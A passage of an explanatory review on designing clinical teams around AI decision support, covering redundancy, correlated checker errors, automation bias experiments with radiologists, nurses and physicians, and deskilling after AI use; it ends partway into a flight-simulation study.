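# Team Design for AI-Assisted Clinical Decisions: Redundancy and Accountability

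## Clinical teams, decision support and the path of an error to the patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses or pharmacists a prediction, an alert, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have long used simple forms of it, such as a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that interact. Newer forms use machine-learning models trained on the records of many earlier patients to estimate a risk, analyze a scan or propose a dose.

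AI decision-support tools enter workplaces where people already check one another's work and where mistakes already do serious harm. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors that clinicians and language models have in common, cites an estimate that diagnostic error leaves 795,000 people a year in the United States dead or permanently disabled. Whether a wrong recommendation adds to that number depends partly on the software and partly on whether the people around the patient catch each other's mistakes or all make the same one.

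### What goes in and what comes out

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, acknowledges in its industry guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people use the term "clinical decision support" broadly, for anything from reminders and order templates to diagnostic software. Four kinds of decision support matter most for a hospital team.

A risk alert uses data already in the electronic record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to produce a score or an alarm. In intensive care, the usual targets are general deterioration and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) describes models that predict both hours ahead. The alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold, and whoever sets the threshold has to balance missed patients against false alarms. Even a correct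 alarm means only that something may be wrong with the patient, so the staff still have to work out what the problem is and what to do.

An image reader takes in a scan, an X-ray or a microscope slide. It may mark a suspicious spot, grade severity or give a diagnosis, such as whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed. The image stays on the screen, so a radiologist can look at the marked spot and disagree.

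A treatment recommender uses a diagnosis and the patient's history and test results to produce a ranked list of options or a single drug, plan or dose. The FDA guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes the example of software that proposes a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A dose is the barest of these outputs because it is only a number, so a wrong dose can be hard to distinguish from a correct one.

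A language-model consultant takes in free text and can answer almost any clinical question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes one called AI Consult, which gave clinicians feedback at the key decision points of every outpatient visit, whereas older tools had covered single problems such as drug interactions. The study reports that it reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested language models on cases from real consultations, found substantial rates of harmful errors, most of them omissions of something the patient needed. Those results apply to the models of 2025, but omissions are hard to catch in any year because the clinician sees a sensible list and has to think of what isn't on it.

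### Adjuncts and tools that act alone

An adjunct is a tool whose output is one input to a decision that a clinician makes and could make without the tool. A drug pump that measured blood pressure and changed its own flow rate would not be an adjunct, because it would act without a clinician's decision. Pinsky and colleagues expected decision support in intensive care to remain an adjunct for now. One of their reasons was that the software lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening around the patient and what is likely to happen next.

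"Could make without it" is the harder part of the definition to meet. If a junior doctor doesn't know the right dose and has thirty seconds to find it, the tool has in effect chosen the dose, whoever signs the order. The FDA text in Innolitics' transcript addresses the same problem. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a device, but only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The agency holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. A sepsis alarm is therefore regulated as a device.

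The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a drift in clinical work from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as "the final filter". It adds that this arrangement assumes people review consistently, which they often do not. Another AHRQ text proposes treating AI as a member of the diagnostic team, although the usual definitions of a team include only people and class technology as an ancillary tool. Whether AI is called a team member or a tool seems less important than whether anyone at the bedside could have reached the decision alone.

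### How a hospital team already checks itself

Several clinicians handle an ordinary drug order. A prescriber, often a junior doctor, chooses the drug and the dose. A pharmacist checks the order against the patient's other medicines and kidney function. A bedside nurse prepares the drug, gives it and watches how the patient responds. During the ward round, the daily visit to each patient's bed, a senior doctor reviews the plan and can overrule it. For hard decisions that can wait, such as choosing a cancer treatment, several specialists may meet in a case conference.

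Intensive care units vary in how much of this apparatus they have in place. In *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units*, 98% of units reported that the attending (senior) physician regularly joined rounds, 94% the bedside nurse and 85% a pharmacist. About 81% had rounds with all three. One respondent wrote that "overlapping responsibility hopefully results in catching 'near misses' or mistakes", but the survey collected opinions and did not count errors caught. Another respondent complained that some team members go several patients without contributing anything.

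The evidence for including a pharmacist is firmer. *The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists*, a literature review, cites a 1999 *JAMA* study in which a pharmacist joined an intensive care team on its rounds. Preventable harm from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 events per 1,000 patient days. Most such studies came from North America, so Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, tested the approach in a system where pharmacists had no established role on the ward. They also reported fewer prescribing errors.

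Nurses are the last people who can stop a medication error before it reaches the patient. *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals*, a study of incident reports, found that prescribing errors were mostly caught before they reached the patient, while errors in giving the drug mostly did reach the patient, usually without harm. This is what one would expect if each later person has another chance to stop an error. Incident reports include only what somebody noticed and wrote down, so they can't show how many errors nobody noticed. The same study cites earlier counts in which critical care nurses caught anywhere from one error a week to two in an eight-hour shift.

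Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023), in *Attempting to protect self and patient*, interviewed 20 nurses and nursing managers from intensive care units about how they catch errors. The nurses evaluated the situation, identified the error, analysed it, worked out who should correct it and then tried to limit its effects. A nurse who thinks a dose is wrong often has to persuade someone else to change the order.

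The standard picture of such a chain is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason described for doctors in the *BMJ* article *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it. An error that gets through one slice is usually stopped by another, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or unreliable alarms, which result from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. A faulty recommendation tool is a latent condition, because the fault is present from the day of installation on every ward that runs the software but has no effect until a patient's case triggers it.

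*Hot cheese*, which offers a rival model, repeats a common criticism that Reason's model is simple and static. "Static" is a little unfair, since Reason's holes open, shut and move. But a row of separate slices makes it easy to forget that one cause can put a hole in several of them at once. Reason allowed for this when he wrote that mishaps fall into patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people.

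### Redundancy, and the single fault that defeats it

Redundancy means that more than one person or system can catch the same error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor and a pharmacist each miss one wrong dose in ten. If their misses are independent, one wrong dose in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same doses because both trusted the same screen, one in ten gets past both, and the pharmacist catches none of the errors the doctor missed.

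Safety engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault, such as a shared wrong recommendation, defeats several checks at once. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* applies this idea to language models that hospitals use as second readers. A second reader makes care safer only if it does not fail "on the same cases for the same reasons" as the clinician. The number of people who reviewed an order is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

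The usual protection is an independent check, which a person makes without first seeing the answer under review. For example, a pharmacist can work out the dose and then compare it with the order, rather than read the order and judge whether it is plausible. The FDA uses the phrase "independently review" differently, to describe a clinician examining the basis of a recommendation after the software has displayed it. That review may be careful, but it does not provide the independence that redundancy requires, because the clinician has already seen the answer.

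Seeing the answer first matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. This leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, induced both in medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Withholding a safe medicine after a false alarm counted as a commission error, and prescribing a dangerous one when the software gave no warning counted as an omission error.

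The reason people follow wrong advice is not fully settled. Some stop checking, but Lyell and colleagues also point to experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and followed the wrong advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". If that is right, requiring doctors to open the chart before accepting a recommendation will not be enough. Hospitals would want to buy a system that is rarely wrong, but the AHRQ account of AI review warns that people monitor such systems less well.

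### Two meanings of "tightly coupled"

People who write about safety often call hospitals tightly coupled, and they can mean nearly opposite things by it.

The older sense of coupling comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled process as one that allows no delay, runs in a fixed order, offers only one way to reach the goal and has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A fault in one step therefore spreads to the next before anyone can stop it. A university is loosely coupled because a dean who makes a bad decision can delay or reverse it. Perrow's second variable is complexity, by which he meant parts that interact in ways nobody planned, for instance because they share a connection. He argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine and get past the safeguards, however hard people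 try to prevent it.

Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures occurred together, and the operators could have handled any one of them on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits the insight of a person who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest. This person was close to an independent check, because they had not spent those two hours working from the wrong explanation.

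Perrow included hospitals among the systems his theory covers, and AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of his book for people who work on patient safety, describes them as the only tightly coupled health care organisations. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, however, calls the theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what good design can do, and Perrow himself noted that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once it had separation rules and narrow flight lanes. A whole hospital is also too large a unit to classify, because staff have minutes to act on a drug running into a vein but weeks to act on a new cholesterol tablet. A better test, which a *Book Review* on the theory suggests, is whether things happen slowly "on the scale of human thinking times".

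Researchers who study teams also use "tight coupling" to describe people who work on the same patient at the same time and depend on one another's information. The nurse knows how the patient looked an hour ago, the pharmacist knows what the kidneys can clear, and each can correct the other, which helps the team catch errors. "Close coordination" is a plainer term for this sense, and "little slack" is a plainer term for Perrow's. An intensive care round has close coordination and little slack. Its members can correct one another within seconds, and they also tend to hear the AI's answer at the same moment.

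### A wrong dose on an intensive care round

In this invented case, a 67-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis. Her blood pressure keeps falling despite fluids, so she needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too low a dose leaves her organs short of blood, while too high a dose can strain her heart and cut off blood flow to her fingers and gut.

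At nine, a senior doctor, a junior doctor, a pharmacist and the bedside nurse reach a patient's bed on the morning round. The hospital's treatment recommender has calculated a starting dose from her record. The dose on the junior doctor's screen is more than twice what it should be, and nothing marks it as unusual. The junior doctor reads it aloud and starts to type the order. The senior doctor is thinking about the next patient, who is sicker. The pump is ready, and the drug will take effect within minutes once the nurse starts the pump.

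| Who could stop it | At what moment | With what information |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor (prescriber) | Before signing the order | The record, the AI's number, and the usual dose range if she knows it or looks it up |
| Senior doctor | On hearing the number read aloud | Experience with similar patients and the overall plan, but perhaps no view of the screen |
| Pharmacist | On the round, or when reviewing the signed order | Drug references, kidney function, other medicines, the recorded weight |
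| Bedside nurse | When setting the pump, and then minute by minute | The pump's dose limits, the monitor and the patient herself |

The table omits case conferences because they could not meet in time. In a unit where the pharmacist doesn't join rounds, the pharmacist's only check is a review of the signed order, and in an emergency the nurse may have started the pump by then.

How much redundancy four people actually provide depends on where the wrong number came from. Suppose somebody typed the patient's weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, and the tool scales its dose by weight. The junior doctor who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. So will a pharmacist who recalculates the dose without looking at the AI's answer, because the calculation starts from the same wrong weight. The nurse, who has turned the patient in bed twice since midnight, is most likely to notice that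 150 kilograms is wrong, provided the weight is on a screen the nurse has reason to look at.

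## How well one clinician catches wrong AI advice

On that round, everyone within earshot heard the AI's number before working out their own dose. The protection each of them offers depends on how often a person in that position rejects a wrong answer. Several research groups have measured this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. The results are most useful when the same study also records how clinicians do with no advice. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the cases were hard, and a high score may be partly due to correct advice.

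### Radiologists and a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The next 40 included 12 that were wrong.

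The AI was simulated, but the readers believed that its suggestions came from a newly developed product. The experiment therefore measured how they respond to advice labeled as AI, and its results don't show how good a real mammography system is.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
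| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader typically got two or three of the 12 images with wrong suggestions right, and a very experienced reader got five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that used a mostly correct system and tracked only everyday accuracy would have trouble telling which radiologists were good at catching errors.

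Inexperienced readers were also more biased when the suggested category was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

These figures probably don't apply directly to a working clinic. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI. Correct suggestions may therefore account for some of the 80% accuracy on the other images, and nobody knows how the radiologists would have done on the 12 difficult ones without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate could also have made the readers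 more suspicious than they would be at work, since they met a wrong suggestion on nearly every third image.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a wrong dose could be as persuasive when a colleague reads it aloud as when it appears on a screen.

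### Errors that nobody flags

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues has the comparison that the mammography study lacks. Its 120 medical students each worked through nine prescribing scenarios, every one containing one clearly dangerous drug order. With no software checking for errors, the students missed the dangerous order in 49% of scenarios. Accurate alerts cut that to 8%. When the software was running but didn't warn them about the dangerous order, they missed it in 78% of scenarios, far more often than with no software.

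False alarms had an even larger effect. Students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of the scenarios where the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% without the software. The system included a drug reference, and the researchers had told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a measurable difference.

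This was a 2017 study of students and simple alerts, but a similar pattern has since appeared among working specialists using an AI image reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of breast screening in which, according to Sánchez, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI.

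Eye-tracking data showed that readers looked at the cancer cases less often and more briefly when the AI had failed to mark anything. This suggests that they missed cancers by not looking at them enough, rather than by looking and failing to recognize them, so making readers inspect the whole image might help. The study was small and its images contained far more AI errors than a normal screening list, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

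### Joint activity testing

The experiments so far sort advice into right and wrong. Advice from real algorithms often falls in between, as when a model gives a dying patient a 40% risk. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, developed a method called joint activity testing to cover the whole range. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

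The researchers choose cases on which the algorithm does well, poorly and in between. People then judge the cases with and without the algorithm's help. For each case, the researchers measure how much the help improved or worsened the human judgment. They plot that change against how right or wrong the algorithm was, to show how person and algorithm perform together as the algorithm gets worse. A single average would hide this, because a tool that helps a little on most patients and does great damage on a few can still improve performance on average.

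In the 2025 study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. Every case used the same basic display of vital signs and laboratory results. Participants saw this display alone, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations marking relevant data, or with both. They then rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

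Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's press release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) summarised the drop in performance as "over 100% degradation", which is easy to misread as meaning that every nurse got every case wrong or that the number of errors doubled.

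The percentage is relative to how well participants distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided nurses' concern averages 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction lowers a nurse's concern for an emergency patient by 4 points, her judgment is 100% worse, and she is about as worried about that patient as she would normally be about a non-emergency one. At 120%, her concern drops by nearly 5 points, and she is less worried about the emergency patient than she would normally be about a non-emergency one.

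The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Participants who saw a misleading prediction for one of these cases tended to get it wrong as well, even though redundancy should work best when the person can correct the machine's errors. Morey, Rayo and Woods found that participants could not reliably recognize whether a prediction was right, and the researchers do not attribute this to laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the AI.

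Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to establish how experienced intensive care staff would behave. Participants also monitored patients remotely and could not examine them in person. The three researchers have an interest in the method because they developed it and are building software to help others use it. Still, 462 people is a large sample for this kind of work, and the study includes a no-AI baseline against which to measure the damage.

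The evidence conflicts on whether experience helps. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that years of practice do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced readers recovered more often, but there were only five of them, and they still got more than half of the images wrong when the AI was wrong. Making the most senior person the final check is a weaker safeguard than most people would assume.

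### Physicians trained to question a language model

Better training is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

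All the physicians could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual medical resources. Half of them received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Blinded physicians scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

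The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages understate the harm, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it scored about 28 points lower on the three with them. Consulting the model was also optional, and roughly 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Some physicians may therefore never have seen the errors.

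ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the trial gives no reason to think a physician would notice the remaining ones more readily.

Physicians in the trial missed many errors even after 20 hours of instruction, which included practice in doubting the model. The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

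*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up trial, had 72 AI-trained physicians judge six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

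That is encouraging, although the true effect could be quite small. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so part of the improvement came from having three more models check the answer. If those models made the same mistake as the first, the light would presumably be green when it should be red.

### Do explanations help?

Dratsch suggested a different remedy in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, the radiological society that published his study. He proposed teaching users how the system reaches its answers, as well as showing them its confidence and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Many designers have a similar hope for explainable AI, which is software that gives reasons with its answers. If a doctor can see why the AI chose a dose, they reason, the doctor should be able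 to spot a bad reason and reject the dose.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested how well 19 intensive care physicians caught wrong AI advice in a hospital simulation suite. The task closely resembles catching a wrong dose on a ward round. Each physician assessed a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis, looked at the chart and the monitor, and told a nurse how much fluid and vasopressor to give over the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation that was either safe or deliberately unsafe, and the physician could change the prescription.

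The screen showed the recommendation together with four kinds of explanation: similar examples from the training data, the measurements that had mattered most, expected mortality, and how the AI valued its choice against alternatives. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. If they were using the explanations to catch bad advice, they should have looked at them longer when the advice was unsafe.

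The physicians did notice that something was off. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones, and almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to count as evidence with so few people. Afterwards, they rated the explanations fairly useful, 3.2 out of 4 on average, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations.

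The physicians also did not simply adopt the dangerous vasopressor doses. Their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. This result is more encouraging about relying on a single human check than most of those above. But the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme, and the physicians had committed to a dose before seeing it. The junior doctor on the invented ward round had no dose of her own in mind, and a dose only twice as high as it should be may look less alarming than the extreme ones in the study.

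This study can't rule out that explanations help. The researchers report that it was too small to detect a modest difference in attention. A more basic problem is that each patient's explanation was the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even careful reading would have given a physician no clue that the advice was unsafe. A real system's explanations might sometimes contain such clues.

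A 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues used written patient cases to test how AI explanations affect clinicians' accuracy. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI across three diagnoses. A standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times the gain from the standard model without explanations.

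With explanations added, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the same results as 61.7% correct without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was not statistically significant. Explanations may have helped slightly, but even if the average difference is real, they recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

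In the Ohio State study, adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. The annotations marked the data that mattered for each patient, sometimes data that contradicted the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said in the university's release "swept everything else away". Another 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that less experienced physicians benefited from a language model's suggestions. Biased answers sharply reduced the benefit, and additional step-by-step reasoning from the model did not restore it.

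These disappointing results may be partly due to how many explanations are made. The software often produces them after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did. Sánchez notes that such explanations can change when the input changes slightly, and that two methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer may also make a clinician trust that answer more. The traffic light in the follow-up trial warned physicians which recommendations to doubt, without giving reasons. On present evidence, that looks more promising than better-written explanations.

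### When the reviewer loses skill

All of these experiments test clinicians who learned to do the job without the AI. After months or years of working with it, they may become worse at the job itself, which is usually called deskilling. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

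According to Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reviewed past records from four Polish endoscopy centers that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, which measured the doctors' unaided performance before and after AI became part of their routine.

The data covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

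The study was observational and didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may vary with the season, and comparing two three-month periods can't rule out either. The study also covers one country and one kind of work, and it doesn't show whether the decline lasts.

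Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The endoscopists might have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days when the AI was off. Sánchez leaves open whether the cause is cognitive, behavioural or organisational. A hospital would need to know which, because practice without the AI might restore a lost skill but not help if the schedule leaves too little time.

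A better study would need clinicians who never receive the AI, working in the same months as those who do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines what such a study should measure. The "skilling effect" at a given time is the average outcome for decision-makers who had the algorithm until then and have just lost it, minus the average outcome if they had never had it. If higher outcomes are better, a negative effect means that exposure has made unaided work worse.

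Wang and Baiocchi separate this from a "habituation effect", which compares people who have used the algorithm all along with people seeing it for the first time. The two effects can move in different directions. As a doctor learns to use the tool, their performance with it might improve while their performance without it declines. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the algorithm, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. Seasonal changes would then affect all the groups. Such trials are uncommon. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure at all.

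Until somebody runs one in colonoscopy, the Polish result is an early warning. It also has to be weighed against the tool's benefits. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The two studies' patients and baseline rates differ too much to subtract one result from the other, but a hospital could plausibly find more adenomas overall with the AI on while its doctors became worse at finding them without it.

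The unaided detection rate matters most, though, if the doctor is meant to catch the AI's errors. When the AI marks a growth, the endoscopist only has to look at the spot and decide. When the AI misses one, she has to find it herself, with the same skill she would use without the AI. If that skill declines, she will miss more of the growths that the AI misses. The hospital may not notice, because detection with the AI can stay high as long as the AI works well.

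Something similar could happen with drug doses, although none of these studies tested it. A junior doctor who has accepted the recommender's number for two years may no longer know the usual range for a vasopressor, or may never have learned it. The tool would then no longer be an adjunct for her, even though the software and the hospital's rules had not changed. Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate two warning signs, how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it, but notes that neither has yet been validated as a measure of safety.

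## What a second check adds, and when it adds nothing

Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave wrong answers on more than half of the images where the suggested category was wrong. The usual remedy for an unreliable checker is to add another one. How much this helps depends on how often each checker misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

### Two checkers and one wrong recommendation

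Suppose two clinicians check the same wrong recommendation. Each misses the error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, knowing that one of them missed an error doesn't help to predict whether the other did. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The formula above follows from the definition of correlation, but there is a more intuitive way to derive it. Suppose the two clinicians effectively share one judgment on a fraction r of recommendations, perhaps because they both trust the same screen, and judge the rest separately. Both miss with probability p when they share a judgment and p² when they judge separately. The overall probability that both miss is therefore r·p + (1 − r)·p², which rearranges to the formula.

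The very experienced mammogram readers failed on 54.5% of the images with wrong suggestions, so p = 0.545.

| Correlation r | Both checkers miss | Errors missed by the first checker that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 23% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 0% |

The second checker catches nearly half of all errors when working alone, but at a correlation of 0.5 catches fewer than one in four of the errors the first checker missed. A hospital that tested its checkers one at a time would therefore overestimate what the second one adds.

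Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. If all the checkers rely on one shared judgment in half of cases, a third checker lowers the chance that everyone misses the error from 42% to 35%, and a fourth lowers it to 32%. No number of checkers can bring it below 27%.

The calculation assumes that the two checkers are equally good. Its value of p comes from an experiment with five radiologists, and the value for a pharmacist checking a dose could be quite different. Most generously, the calculation assumes that the checkers resolve every disagreement correctly, so that one objection is enough to stop a wrong recommendation.

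On a real ward, the person who objects may lose the argument. If objections to wrong recommendations succeed half the time, the pair lets through exactly as many errors as one checker would, however correlated their errors are. If they succeed less often, for instance because senior staff usually overrule the junior colleague who noticed the problem, the pair lets through more errors than one checker would.

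### What the extra check costs

Checkers also stop safe recommendations. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly stops 29% of them, and either checker can stop a recommendation alone. If they judge independently, both let a safe recommendation through with probability 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the pair stops about half of all safe recommendations.

False alarms add up because most recommendations from a useful system are safe. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One checker stops 9 of the wrong ones and 284 of the safe ones. Two independent checkers stop 14 of the wrong ones and 486 of the safe ones. The second checker therefore catches five more errors but stops about 200 more safe recommendations, or roughly 40 for each extra error caught.

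Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after a stop. If a pharmacist repeats a calculation in one minute, 40 stops take 40 minutes, which seems worthwhile to prevent a serious overdose. But a patient whose blood pressure is falling could suffer harm while the team debates a vasopressor dose that was correct.

A hospital could instead require both checkers to object before stopping an order. Independent checkers would then stop only about 8% of safe recommendations, but also only 21% of wrong ones. If either checker can stop an order, correlation between them means they hold up less safe advice as well as catching less wrong advice. At a correlation of 0.5, they hold up 39% of safe advice rather than 50%, because they behave more like one person.

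### Why two people miss the same error

The most obvious reason two people make the same mistake is that they see the same AI output. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, a false alarm from the software raised the share of scenarios in which students withheld a safe medicine from 7% to 64%. At those rates, two students working separately would both make that mistake about 0.5% of the time without the software and about 41% of the time if both saw the false alarm.

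The mammography figure of 54.5% already includes this effect, since every reader saw the wrong suggestion. Readers' errors are probably still correlated, because some wrong suggestions are more convincing than others. For example, almost anyone would question a dose ten times too high, but everyone might miss one that is 30% too high.

Sharing the same data has a similar effect, and hiding the AI's answer doesn't prevent it, as in the invented case of the weight entered in pounds.

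Deference also makes people fail on the same cases. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared. A junior nurse who spots an error but keeps quiet has not stopped it, so it counts as a miss in the formula.

Finally, each checker may rely on the other. People tend to put in less effort when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on errors with automated aids, cites an experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

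This kind of reliance can cancel the benefit of a second check even if the checkers' misses are uncorrelated. Suppose each checker relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and each one's miss rate rises from 54.5% to 74%. About 55% of errors would then get past both checkers, roughly as many as one careful person would miss alone.

### Crews and solo performers in a flight simulation

Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, directly tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, the same question a hospital faces. Their 1990s experiment used a simple flight simulation.

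In the simulation, an automated aid told participants when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. Participants knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check every instruction by looking at another part of the same screen.

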